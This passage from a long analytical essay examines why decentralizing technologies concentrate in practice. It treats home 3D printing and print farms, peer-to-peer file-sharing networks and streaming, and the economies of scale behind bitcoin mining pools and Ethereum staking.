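The crossing point shifts a lot when prices change. If a busy print shop today can make a small part for $2, and a durable mold costs $10,000 and makes parts for 30 cents each, printing is cheaper up to about 5,900 parts. Print shops already sought orders of this size in the boom years. Zaleski (2015) described a Brooklyn company, Voodoo Manufacturing, that aimed at customers who needed no more than 10,000 units.

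A household that wants one comb can buy one of a million identical combs, each of which carries one cent of the cost of a $10,000 mold. Printing's large advantage at the top of the table therefore doesn't apply to the comb, because the cost of the mold is divided among everyone who wants the same design. Home printing makes economic sense mainly for objects that few other people want, spare parts that nobody stocks, and things that shops aren't allowed to sell, such as some gun parts.

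Michigan Tech's *3-D Printing Sweeping Toy Industry Off the Shelves* (2017) takes the opposite view, saying that home printing from free designs had already had a multimillion-dollar impact on the toy industry. It also projects that the toy and game market would be worth $135 billion in 2020. Even a $100 million impact would be less than 0.1% of that, and some people who print a free toy would never have bought one.

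### The boom, the retreat and the print farms

Investors took the forecast of home 3D printing seriously for about three years. In 2013 Stratasys, which made industrial printers, bought the home-printer company MakerBot for about $400 million in stock. By 2015 MakerBot was closing its shops and laying off staff, and in 2016 it handed production to a contract manufacturer. Shares in 3D Systems, a rival of Stratasys, passed $90 in January 2014 but were below $10 when the company dropped its Cube home printer at the end of 2015.

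Anderson offered 3D Robotics, the drone maker he had co-founded, as proof that a newcomer could compete in aerospace. It had factories in San Diego and Tijuana, but it stopped making drones in 2016 because it could not match the prices of DJI, a much larger manufacturer in Shenzhen.

Home printers then became much better and cheaper, and sales recovered. China exported 3.62 million 3D printers in the first half of 2026, up 90 percent on a year earlier, at an average price of about 2,650 yuan, or less than $400. Millions of people and small businesses now own a machine that only companies could afford in the 1990s, so ownership of the equipment has decentralized. The effect on factories is still tiny. At Bowyer's rate of a comb a day, all the printers exported in that half-year would match the output of 15 of his injection-molding machines. At a more realistic twenty combs a day, they would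 match about 300.

Worldwide revenue from all 3D printing reached $24.2 billion in 2025, according to ASTM International (2026), a standards body. *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again* gives a lower figure from another research firm. Even the higher estimate is only about 0.15 percent of the roughly $16 trillion of value that manufacturing adds worldwide each year, and this overstates printing's share because its revenue includes the cost of materials and machines.

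Many of the new "home" printers are in print farms, workshops that run large numbers of them together. Tan counts several thousand farms in China with about 300,000 machines in total, and the largest farm has 15,000. Xinhua's *3D printing fuels a creative boom in Chinese New Year gifting* (2026) describes one in Shenzhen, where technicians tend hundreds of printers making holiday goods in batches. *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026), from the market research firm CONTEXT, finds that farms increasingly drive demand for the cheapest class of printer, in the United States as well as China. Tan explains that farms buy more machines whenever orders exceed capacity, while a family that has one printer seldom wants another soon.

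The farms partly bear out Anderson's forecast, since they are smaller and more numerous than the factories they compete with. The online services partly bear it out too. JLC, a Chinese circuit-board supplier that takes small orders over the web, owned 1,355 printers by the end of 2025. People without equipment can now get their ideas made far more easily than in 2005, though usually on a company's machine.

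Printer production is far more concentrated than printer use. Four Chinese companies, Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic, shipped 88 percent of printers costing under $2,500 in the first quarter of 2026, by CONTEXT's count. Bambu Lab alone had 37 percent in 2025, according to CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026). If it kept that share, the other three had 51 percent between them, and the largest of those had at least 17 percent. Two companies would then have had a majority, which gives a Nakamoto coefficient of 2. These firms can sell printers for less than most smartphones because they produce in large volumes and can buy nearly every component locally.

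Bambu Lab also runs MakerWorld, a library of nearly 3 million printable models, and sells plastic on spools with chips that identify it to the printer. In January 2025 the company announced new control software that would require outside programs to get the company's authorization before starting a print. After owners protested, it added a mode that skips the check. Bowyer had predicted that owners would defeat any artificial restriction by redesigning their machines. In this case they kept control of their printers by pressuring the manufacturer instead.

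### Custom products from central plants

3D printing has almost completely taken over the manufacture of shells for custom hearing aids, each of which has to fit one person's ear canal. An audiologist takes an impression of the ear and the manufacturer scans it. Industrial printers then make the shells in trays, and technicians install the electronics. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, economists at the World Bank, found in 2019 that trade in hearing aids rose by more than half, compared with similar goods, in the decade after the industry switched to printing. Trade should have fallen if printing favored local production.

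Dental aligners, the clear plastic trays that straighten teeth, come from even larger plants. Align Technology, which makes Invisalign, prints a mold for each stage of each patient's treatment and forms a plastic sheet over it. It can make about a million aligners a day. A few plants, including a very large one in Mexico, supply patients around the world.

Customized products don't have to be made locally, though Gershenfeld and Anderson tended to treat customization and local production as one development. To customize a product, a manufacturer needs information about the customer, and a scan of someone's teeth can be sent across the world in seconds. The dental aligner made from that scan weighs a few grams and is part of a treatment that costs thousands of dollars, so shipping hardly affects the price. The central plant keeps its printers busy with other patients' orders and spreads the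 cost of software, inspection and regulatory approval over all of them. Some orthodontists print aligners in their own offices, mainly to save the patient a wait. Local production needs some advantage like this, because printers can make customized objects just as easily in a factory as in people's homes.

### Drone parts in Ukraine

Ukraine has the best example of decentralized 3D printing that remained useful. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, thousands of volunteers have printed parts for the army in homes and small workshops. They make camera mounts, antenna holders, bomb fins and mechanisms that let small drones drop grenades. Networks such as DrukArmy collect soldiers' requests, distribute tested designs and send the finished parts to the front.

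Several of the usual limits on desktop manufacturing don't apply in Ukraine. Designs change within weeks as each side adapts to the other's jamming and tactics, so a part may be obsolete before anyone has made the several thousand copies needed to pay for a mold. The parts are small, need little finish and often fly only once. Demand from the army keeps the printers running, and volunteers can use shared designs without knowing how to model parts. Much of the labor is unpaid. Above all, dispersal has a value it lacks in peacetime, because Russian missiles can destroy a large factory but not thousands of spare bedrooms.

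Even so, the volunteers decentralized only the location and ownership of the printing. The motors, cameras and chips in Ukrainian drones come largely from Chinese factories, as do most of the printers. Centralized production of drone parts is also growing where manufacturers can protect their plants. EOS, a German maker of industrial printers, announced in 2026 that a military drone manufacturer had given it the largest contract in its history.

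## Peer-to-peer networks: coordination, free riding and convenience

Copying a music file costs almost nothing, and by 2000 millions of households already owned the equipment to share one. Peer-to-peer networks therefore avoided the high unit costs that held back home power and desktop manufacturing, and for about a decade they did extremely well. Werbach (2008), in *The Implications of Video Peer-to-Peer on Network Usage*, cited a 2004 estimate that BitTorrent alone used more than a third of the world's internet bandwidth. He wrote that "to a first approximation, video Peer-to-Peer file transfers are the Internet", and he expected the traffic to keep growing. Today, however, companies' servers deliver nearly all online music and video.

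### How three networks shared files

A file-sharing network has to help users find a file and then transfer it between them. A network can centralize either job or both (Klumpp, 2013, *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement*).

Napster, which opened in June 1999, decentralized only the transfer of files. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling against the company, describes the process. A user put music files in a folder, and Napster's program sent their names, but not the files, to the company's servers, which indexed the shared files on all the machines connected at that moment. Someone who searched for a song chose from a list of matches and received the internet address of the machine that held it. The file then went directly from that machine to theirs. At its peak, the index listed about 80 million songs.

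Gnutella, released in 2000, had no central index. In the original program, each machine stayed connected to four others. It sent a search to those four, they passed it to their other neighbors, and so on for five steps. Any machine with a matching file sent an answer back along the same path. No company had to take part, and anyone could write a compatible program.

BitTorrent removed the need for a publisher to own a big server by making downloaders supply each other (Cohen 2003, *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*). The publisher cuts a file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and posts a small description of the file on a website. The description includes a digital fingerprint of each piece, so that downloaders can reject corrupted ones, and the address of a "tracker", a server that helps downloaders find each other. The publisher must upload at least one complete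 copy, and downloaders trade the pieces among themselves. They usually start with the rarest, which makes it less likely that a piece will vanish when someone leaves.

Trading is reciprocal. Each machine normally uploads to four others and updates the selection every ten seconds, favoring those that have recently sent it data fastest. It also gives one machine a trial upload, regardless of what that machine has sent, and changes the recipient every thirty seconds. The trials let newcomers obtain data to trade.

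BitTorrent was at first more centralized than Gnutella because it relied on websites for search and on servers called trackers to connect users to each other. Later versions let users' computers do the trackers' work, but most people still found files through websites such as The Pirate Bay.

### The cost of searching without an index

If each machine has *n* connections and a search travels *t* steps, the number of machines it can reach is at most

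*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)² + … + *n*(*n* − 1)ᵗ⁻¹.

Under Gnutella's original settings, each machine had four connections and a search travelled five steps, so it could reach at most 484 machines (4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324), however many were online. With eight connections and seven steps, a search could reach 1.1 million. But Ritter (2001), in *Gnutella Can't Scale*, calculated that one search for "grateful dead live" would then generate about 800 megabytes of traffic across the network.

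The figure from Ritter, one of Napster's founding developers, is too high. The search itself accounts for only 91 megabytes. The rest is answers, because he assumed that 12 percent of the machines would each return ten results, for a total of 1.3 million, which is more than anyone needs.

His conclusion holds even if we don't count the answers to searches. Suppose a million people each search once every ten minutes, and every machine receives each 83-byte search once. Each machine then receives about 1,670 searches, or 1.1 megabits, a second, which is twenty times the capacity of a dial-up modem. A central index would receive the same traffic, but in one place instead of in a million homes. *Search and Replication in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, by Lv, Cao and colleagues, who had no rival network to defend, also concluded that flooding overwhelms large systems. According to *Hypernets*,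 when Napster's legal troubles drove some 50,000 users a day to Gnutella, machines on dial-up lines caused it to break into disconnected groups of about 200.

Gnutella's developers largely fixed the problem by having machines with fast connections handle searches for slower ones. From about 2003, programs also became more selective about which neighbors they passed a search to, as *How Gnutella scaled to handle query traffic* (2026) explains. Decentralized search was possible, but it took years of engineering to approach what Napster's index had done from the start.

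### Unreliable peers and free riders

Storage suffers more than search when machines come and go. Charles Blake and Rodrigo Rodrigues (2003) made the argument in *High Availability, Scalable Storage, Dynamic Peer Networks: Pick Two*. If a network promises to keep files available, then whenever a machine leaves for good, the others must copy what it held to a replacement. On average, each machine must therefore devote to repairs an upload rate of at least

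data stored per machine ÷ average time a machine stays in the network.

A machine that stores 100 gigabytes and stays in the network for 30 days has to upload about 310 kilobits a second around the clock to help replace copies lost when other machines leave. Many home connections in 2003 could upload at less than half that rate. If machines stay for a year, the requirement falls to 25 kilobits a second. Home users had plenty of spare disk space, but it was of little use for dependable storage unless their machines also stayed in the network. Gnutella and BitTorrent avoided this repair traffic by not guaranteeing that files would remain available, so a file could disappear when its last holder left.

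Many users also contributed nothing while they were connected. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, recorded the network's messages for 24 hours in August 2000. Of the 33,335 machines they counted, 66 percent shared no files, while the top 1 percent supplied 37 percent of all shared files. Even among the machines that shared files, 63 percent never answered a search, and the busiest 1 percent, about 116 machines, gave 47 percent of the answers. Although Gnutella had no center, it therefore depended on a group small enough to sue, as Adar and Huberman warned.

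Sharing used up a person's bandwidth and brought nothing in return. BitTorrent's reciprocity rule gave people a reason to share, but only until their download finished, and Cohen noted that they frequently stopped uploading then. The rule could also be exploited, as *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* showed with a program designed to do so. Paying peers would give them a reason to stay, but David Rosenthal argues on DSHR's Blog that payment brings economies of scale and so favors large operators.

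Even perfect cooperation could not overcome slow uploads. Peers can download only what other peers upload, so their average download speed cannot exceed their average upload speed. A home line in the early 2000s might receive 1.5 megabits a second but send only 128 kilobits. A network of such lines would take about 12 hours to deliver a 700-megabyte film to each user, while a well-connected server could take about an hour. Fiber lines, which often send as fast as they receive, have since removed this limit for many homes.

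### The copyright cases

Record companies sued Napster within months of its launch. The trial court found that as much as 87 percent of the files on the network might be copyrighted. Napster stored none of the files, but it knew about the copying and could use its index to block it. The courts ordered Napster to block copyrighted files when their owners gave notice. Napster couldn't comply at the scale it had reached, and it shut down in July 2001.

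Klumpp finds that lawsuits generally went after the most centralized function of each network, which pushed developers to decentralize further.

| Network | How users found files | Main legal targets |
|---|---|---|
| Napster | One company's index | The company |
| OpenNap | Indexes run by many volunteers | The volunteers |
| Gnutella | Searches passed between machines | Users and software companies |
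| BitTorrent | Websites and trackers | Website operators |

OpenNap, a copy of Napster, split the index among independent directory servers, but most of them shut down after the recording industry threatened their operators in 2002. Networks with no index were harder to attack. Over five years from 2003, the industry took legal action against about 35,000 individual users, a small fraction of the total. It had more success against software companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a firm that promotes its program as a tool for infringement is liable for its users' infringement, and in 2010 a court shut down LimeWire, the leading Gnutella program.

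Bridy argues in *Is Online Copyright Scalable?* that American copyright law coped well with large numbers of files on companies' servers but failed with peer-to-peer sharing. One notice to a hosting company can remove a file for everybody, but notifying one BitTorrent user leaves every other copy in place. Mass lawsuits against file sharers were a poor substitute.

The cases destroyed companies and probably scared off investors, but they did not stop file sharing. Klumpp cites an estimate that it still made up about 40 percent of internet traffic in 2010, seven years after the suits against users began.

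### The move to streaming

BitTorrent's share of all traffic fell from 31 percent in 2008 to 5 percent in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How streaming video has outpaced file-sharing across the globe*. Its share of uploads took longer to fall. It was about a third in 2013, according to TechSpot's *BitTorrent dethroned as the main source of internet's upstream traffic*, and 22 percent in 2018, according to Fortune's *Netflix consumes 15 percent of global internet bandwidth* (2018). Sandvine's *The Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2024) puts it at 4 percent on fixed lines. Most of these numbers come from Sandvine, which sells traffic-management equipment to internet providers. TorrentFreak's *‘Shocking’ 61% of all Upstream Internet Traffic is P2P* argued in 2008 that such reports disagreed widely and also served as sales material, but the downward trend is too large to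 be an artifact of these problems.

Sandvine's 2024 figure amounts to 46 megabytes uploaded per connection per day. Since each upload is also a download somewhere, BitTorrent probably made up about 0.3 percent of the 14.5 gigabytes that the average connection downloaded. Some users hide their traffic inside encrypted connections called VPNs. If all VPN uploads were BitTorrent, its share of uploads would still be only about 9 percent.

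BitTorrent's share of internet traffic could fall without its users giving up, because total traffic grew roughly sevenfold between 2008 and 2015, by Cisco's estimates. Five percent of the later total was about as much data as 31 percent of the earlier one. A much larger audience for online video arrived, and nearly all of it went to central services.

Convenience seems to explain this better than fear of lawsuits. Klumpp notes that Napster attracted people with instant access to a huge library as well as free music, and the later success of paid services showed that they would pay for the access. Spotify, the largest of the music services, reached 60 percent of fixed-line households on an average day in the sample behind AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025). Piracy has mostly moved from peer-to-peer networks to streaming sites, according to TechSpot. People who pirated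 were evidently willing to break the law and still preferred a central server. Fear of lawsuits may still have played some part in that move, though, because copyright owners mainly sued uploaders, and people who only watch a stream upload nothing.

Spotify's own history is better evidence because its music was licensed, so lawsuits can't explain why it gave up peer-to-peer delivery, though they may explain why Napster did not become a service like Spotify. Spotify's desktop program originally used a peer-to-peer network to deliver music. Gunnar Kreitz and Fredrik Niemelä, who worked on it, reported in 2010 that about 36 percent of the data played came from other users' machines and only 9 percent from Spotify's servers, while the rest was already stored on the listener's machine. Spotify dropped the peer-to-peer network in 2014, when it had enough servers to do without it.

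### Concentration on open networks

Skype, launched in 2003 by two of the founders of the file-sharing program Kazaa, used the same approach for phone calls. Users' machines with good connections helped other users find each other and relayed some of their calls. In December 2010 a software bug crashed many of these machines and took down most of the network for about a day. Microsoft bought Skype in 2011 and the next year replaced these machines with about 10,000 of its own servers. Mobile phones made the change more attractive, since relaying strangers' calls drains a phone's battery, and a server can hold messages for a phone that is switched off.

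Skype decentralized only the location and ownership of its equipment. The company always controlled the program and the accounts, so Microsoft could reorganize the network without asking anyone, and could close Skype in May 2025.

Email has no owner who could do that, but a few companies have gained much of the same power. Gmail alone had an estimated 1.8 billion active accounts in 2024. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu et al., 2021) found that organizations with their own domain names have also been moving their mail to a small number of providers. Spam helps explain this concentration, because a provider that handles mail for a billion people can detect a new spam campaign sooner than a university can, and it spreads the cost of filtering over far more users.

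In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring large senders of email to prove their identity, offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. These rules are reasonable and rely on open standards that anyone can adopt. Still, two companies set them, and a business that ignores them risks losing contact with a large share of its customers.

Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of independently run servers, is less concentrated. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Jiahui He and colleagues, 2023) found that 96 percent of the people it tracked moving there from Twitter joined the largest quarter of servers. That quarter still includes many servers, so the largest server's share is more informative. In 2025 mastodon.social, run by the organization that develops the software, had roughly a third of active users. Mastodon's official app began steering newcomers there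 in 2023 because having to choose a server put people off.

Bluesky, a newer network that had about 40 million accounts in late 2025, also lets anyone run a server. More than 99 percent of accounts were on the company's own servers, so the Nakamoto coefficient for hosting was 1. Bluesky's designers tried to make that less dangerous by letting users take both their posts and their followers to another host, whereas Mastodon users can take only their followers. The right to leave may restrain a dominant host even if few people use it, provided that another host is ready to accept them.

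### Can open protocols keep up?

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messenger Signal, thinks concentration follows from how software improves. As he put it in 2022, "a protocol moves much more slowly than a platform." In *The ecosystem is moving* (2016), he argued that a central service can change everyone's software at once, while an open protocol changes only when many independent developers and operators agree to upgrade. WhatsApp had just finished bringing end-to-end encryption to a billion people, while email, though decades older, still lacked it for almost everyone. Users compare products and tend to move to the ones that improve, while the open network keeps the features it had when its standard settled.

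Web encryption is a partial counterexample. It runs on an open standard, yet AppLogic Networks reports that Google's Chrome browser added protection against future quantum computers in April 2024 and replaced the method with a newer one that November. This could happen quickly because Chrome has most of the browser market and a few large companies run many of the servers it connects to. An open protocol can therefore change quickly, but this is much easier when only a few parties have to act.

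Mark Nottingham, a longtime author of internet standards, argues in RFC 9518, *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), that standards bodies can make concentration less harmful. He doesn't think they can prevent it, since a standard has little effect on economies of scale or users' habits. But a standard can, for example, let users switch providers easily and limit the powers that go with any role that has to be central. Standards bodies can also write open alternatives to functions that one company now controls.

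This answers only part of Marlinspike's argument. Easy switching limits what a dominant provider can get away with, but it doesn't help a small provider develop features faster. Companies also have little reason to adopt a standard that makes their customers easier to lose. Law can give them a reason, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does by requiring WhatsApp to exchange messages with competitors that ask. The first two small services connected in late 2025.

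### Where BitTorrent survives

According to Sandvine, a small number of users now generate much of BitTorrent's traffic. They include scientists who exchange large datasets and people who copy films illegally. If Sandvine's average held across the world's 1.4 billion fixed connections, uploads would total about 64 petabytes a day. Some users keep files available for years without payment, much as others donate computing time to scientific projects such as Folding@home.

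A file needs very few such people. If 20 of them hold complete copies and each is online a fifth of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy is available at any moment is

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8 percent.

An authority trying to remove a file from a peer-to-peer network would have to find nearly every copy, possibly in several countries, before anyone made another. It could more easily act against the websites that list the file. A Swedish court convicted The Pirate Bay's founders in 2009, and courts in many countries have ordered internet providers to block the site, but it has kept coming back.

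BitTorrent's small share of traffic is a poor guide to whether it can keep a particular file in circulation. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers only. Within about a week, someone had posted them on BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or linked to them, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

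## Cryptocurrency: rewards that grow with size

Most people on Gnutella shared no files because they earned nothing for it. Bitcoin gives new coins to the people who maintain its payment record, work known as mining. These rewards attracted so much equipment that mining is now an industry of warehouses full of specialized machines. They also gave large operators an advantage that volunteers sharing music never had.

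### How mining works

A bitcoin payment is a message, signed with the owner's secret key, that transfers coins to someone else. The signature proves that the payer owned the coins, but not that the payer hasn't already spent them. Banks prevent this double spending by keeping the only ledger. In *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System* (2008), Nakamoto proposed publishing all payments and having the users' computers agree on their order.

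A miner gathers recent payments into a block, along with a payment of new coins to itself and a digital fingerprint of the previous block, which links the blocks into a chain. It adds an arbitrary number and runs the block through a hash function, a calculation whose result looks random. If the result falls below a target, the miner publishes the block and keeps the new coins. Otherwise it changes the number and tries again. Finding a winning block takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check the result with a single calculation. Miners build on the chain that took the most work, so anyone altering an old payment must redo that block and all later ones faster than everyone else adds new ones.

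Bitcoin's software adjusts the mining difficulty about every two weeks to keep the average at one block every ten minutes. On November 14, 2026, after blocks had been arriving too slowly, it cut the difficulty by 9 percent, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026).

Nakamoto called the system "one-CPU-one-vote". He tied votes to processors, which cost money, because a vote for each internet address would favor anyone who could get many addresses. But in an e-mail about the proposal, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, he wrote that in a large network ordinary computers would give way to "specialists with server farms of specialized hardware". By 2013 companies were selling chips that could only mine. A typical mining machine now makes 200 trillion attempts a second, roughly as many as ten million laptops.

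### Rosenthal's argument

Specialized chips drove out laptops, but thousands of small firms could still have shared the work. David Rosenthal explained why he expected otherwise in *Economies of Scale in Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2014). His argument has four steps:

1. A participant's income should be proportional to the resources it contributes.
2. Its costs rise less than proportionally, because of economies of scale.
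3. Larger participants therefore earn higher profit margins.
4. They outgrow the rest, until a few of them, or only one, dominate the network.

As an illustration, suppose that a miner with *n* machines earns *n* and spends 0.95 × *n*^0.9.

| Machines | Income | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 | 59.9 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 476 | 52% |

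The network issues new coins at a fixed rate, so when large miners reinvest their profits in more machines, each machine earns less. If income per machine falls by 6 percent, the miner with one machine loses money, while the miner with 100 still has a margin of 36 percent.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) shows why a network can't easily help small miners by dropping the requirement that income be proportional to size. Suppose the network divides rewards according to the square of each miner's size. Three miners with one machine each get a third of the reward, but if two of them merge, they get 4/5 instead of 2/3. If the network uses square roots, which favor small miners, two miners with four machines each get half the reward. But if one of them poses as four separate miners, its share rises to 4/6.

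Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*, proved that the problem extends beyond these examples. If miners are anonymous and gain nothing by merging or by inventing extra identities, the reward scheme must be the same as bitcoin's. This closes a gap in Rosenthal's argument. He thought rewards could in principle grow more slowly than contributions, though such a network would attract few people, but he didn't consider that a large miner could pose as many small ones. To prevent that, someone has to check who is behind each account, and the checker becomes a central authority.

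Electricity prices and access to new chips both suggest that mining costs rise less than proportionally with size. D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026), a snapshot by a seller of mining equipment, put earnings at $31.72 a day for every 1,000 trillion attempts per second. A machine making 200 trillion attempts per second therefore earned $6.34 a day. If it used 17.5 joules per trillion attempts, like the common Antminer S21, it consumed 84 kilowatt-hours a day. That electricity costs $14.28 at a household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, but only $4.20 for a mine that has negotiated a price of 5 cents. Rosenthal adds that manufacturers serve their best customers first, so large miners get each new generation of chips while it is most profitable.

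Some factors favor small miners. A household that already heats with electricity can use a mining machine as a heater and mine almost for free. Large miners also run short of sites and power. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), an economic model of mining, finds that large miners have lower costs per attempt but that capacity limits restrain them more than they restrain small miners.

These limits matter a great deal for Rosenthal's last step. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2018) shows that without such limits, unequal costs are enough to concentrate mining. If two miners both find it worthwhile to buy equipment and one has costs 20 percent lower, that miner must hold at least 20 percent of all mining power. Economies of scale strengthen this result. With the costs in the table, the paper's formula allows at most ten miners, even if they all face the same costs.

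Ownership of the machines doesn't seem to have become that concentrated. MARA, a large American company that mines for itself, found 5.5 percent of blocks in the month to mid-June 2026, according to D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization*. If no owner had more, it would take at least ten owners, and probably many more, to make up a majority of mining. Few owners publish their holdings, so larger ones may exist, but the advantages of size probably run out well before one company owns everything. Control over which payments enter the record is much more concentrated, mainly because mining is a lottery.

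### Why miners join pools

In mid-2026 all miners together made about 929 quintillion attempts a second. For someone with one 200-trillion machine, the average wait for a block was therefore

10 minutes × (929 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (200 × 10¹²) ≈ 46 million minutes, or 88 years.

The total passed 1,000 quintillion in October, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). At that level, the wait was about 95 years. Even at the lower figure, a machine that runs for five years has only a 5.5 percent chance of finding a block.

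Nearly all small miners therefore join pools. The pool's operator sends them a draft block, called a template, with the payments already chosen, and their machines search for a winning number. The miners also report results that meet an easier target, to show how much work they are doing. When any of them wins, the operator divides the money in proportion to the work each has done.

Pools exist because miners need to smooth out their income, but that need doesn't explain why some pools are so large. A pool with 1 percent of mining power finds about 44 blocks in an average month, and its monthly total is typically within 15 percent of that. A pool with 27 percent is typically within 3 percent of its own average. The computer scientist Ittay Eyal, whom Rosenthal quotes in a comment under his post, observed that miners can get steady income from pools "well below 10%".

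The way pools pay miners may explain much of the rest. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists Foundry and AntPool, the two largest, as paying miners for every unit of work whether or not the pool finds a block. The operator then bears the risk of a month with few blocks, and a large operator needs smaller reserves relative to its income to cover that risk. Pooling evens out miners' luck, much as Insull's pooling of customers evened out their peaks in demand.

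Leshno and Strack's theorem suggests that protocol design is unlikely to eliminate pools. In an earlier version of their paper, published in 2019, they conclude that if miners dislike risk, every protocol meeting their conditions gives them a strict incentive to merge. Chen and colleagues found a solution in theory, in which the network itself splits each reward among everyone who reports near misses. This would in effect build the pool into the protocol and remove the need for an operator, but large miners would still have lower costs.

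### What counts as one miner

Each pool normally signs the blocks it finds, so anyone can count them. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (2025), by b10c, a pseudonymous developer who monitors pools, found that six pools mined more than 95 percent of blocks. In May 2017, when pooled mining was least concentrated, the six largest pools mined less than 65 percent.

The signatures can also mislead. b10c suspects that several smaller pools are proxies that pass on AntPool's templates and sign the resulting blocks with their own names. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), b10c compared the templates pools were sending out and found groups whose templates were the same or nearly so. b10c reported further evidence in *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (2025): AntPool and four supposedly separate pools all sent out templates for blocks that broke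 bitcoin's rules, probably because of an error in AntPool's code. With the apparent proxies included, AntPool's group and Foundry together held 60 to 70 percent of mining power over the two years to April 2025.

The mid-2026 figures depend heavily on the counting method. D-Central counts pools by name. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* lists the pools that appear to be AntPool proxies, so their shares can be added to AntPool's. The early-2026 shares by country come from Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hashrate Remains Concentrated As US, Russia, And China Hold 65% Share* (2026).

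| Unit counted | Largest shares (percent) | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pools by name | Foundry 27.2, AntPool 19.0, F2Pool 11.9 | 3 |
| Pools, with apparent proxies added to AntPool | AntPool group 30.5, Foundry 27.2 | 2 |
| Countries | United States 37.4, Russia 16.9, China 12 | 2 |

Adding the proxies raises the share of the largest six from 82 to 94 percent. Hashrate Index's count for a single week gives different shares but the same two coefficients for pools. Mining has become less concentrated by country since 2017, when China alone had more than half.

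*SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher may reasonably treat a mining pool either as one party or as a collection of miners. The choice should depend on the purpose. A researcher studying who can keep a payment out of the record should count the operators who write the block templates. The owners of the machines matter more for judging how quickly an operator could lose its power.

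Some newer pools let miners write their own templates. The best known, OCEAN, had less than 1 percent of mining power in April 2025 and about 3 percent in June 2026. If the large pools also let miners do this, control would spread out even if the same people owned the machines. But most miners seem content to leave the work to an operator.

### Staking and block building

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022. Its users now deposit coins as security, called staking, and the network picks depositors at random to add blocks, with odds proportional to their deposits. This eliminates the warehouses and most of the electricity use. But income is still proportional to the deposit, and one computer can manage hundreds of minimum deposits almost as cheaply as one, so Rosenthal's first two premises still hold.

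In October 2024 Lido, a service that pools deposits, controlled 31.7 percent of Ethereum's staked coins and the exchange Coinbase controlled about 14 percent, according to Rosenthal's ten-year review of his argument. Lido gives depositors a token that they can trade while their coins are locked up, and the token becomes more useful as more people accept it. Ethereum treats a block as final only when depositors with two thirds of the staked coins approve it, so anyone with more than a third can delay this approval. Lido alone was just short of a third, but together with Coinbase it held well over that share. However, Lido divides its deposits among several dozen operators, and its share had fallen to about a quarter by late 2025.

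Building the blocks is even more concentrated. The order of payments can be worth a lot of money, because someone who sees a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price. So when it is their turn to add a block, most depositors auction the job of assembling it to specialist builders. Traders prefer to send their orders to the builders who win most often, so those builders can bid more and win again. One firm, beaverbuild, produced almost half of all blocks in the month before Rosenthal's review.

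*Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against Rosenthal. It tracked seven cryptocurrency systems over their whole lives and found that most had become more decentralized. Block production had spread out on Ethereum but had become more concentrated on bitcoin since late 2021. However, the paper's method doesn't combine identities that belong to the same owner, so a large depositor that splits its coins among many accounts can look like many independent parties, as AntPool's apparent proxies do.

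*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the resources that give participants their votes. Owners can divide, transfer and reuse both mining machines and deposited coins. Once they have paid for a large stock, they can keep the influence it brings without buying it again, though miners must keep paying for electricity. The paper suggests basing influence on something people can't accumulate, such as the live participation of verified humans. That brings back the problem of who verifies them.

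### Who holds the coins

Few people can mine at a profit, so nearly everyone who wants bitcoins has to buy them. Rosenthal predicted in 2014 that paid peer-to-peer networks would need exchanges for this reason. Many customers leave their coins with the exchange, because people who hold their own coins lose them for good if they lose the secret key. The exchange holds the keys, and the customer has only a claim on the company. When the exchange FTX failed in November 2022, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing, although bitcoin's record was working normally.

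In late 2025 exchanges held roughly 2.5 to 3 million of the 20 million bitcoins in existence, and American exchange-traded funds held about 1.3 million more. Most of these funds store their coins with Coinbase, so many investors who chose different funds depend on the same company. About four fifths of all bitcoins were still held outside exchanges and funds, but users are much more concentrated. Coinbase alone has over 100 million registered users, while only tens of thousands of computers run the full bitcoin software.

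Many users also choose coins that a company controls. Stablecoins are coins meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In Rosenthal's review, two stablecoins that don't claim to be decentralized were worth $134 billion together, while the largest that does was worth $5 billion. He concludes that users don't care about decentralization. A reader objected that a few big traders may hold much of that money. The objection is fair, but it can't easily explain a gap of more than twenty to one.

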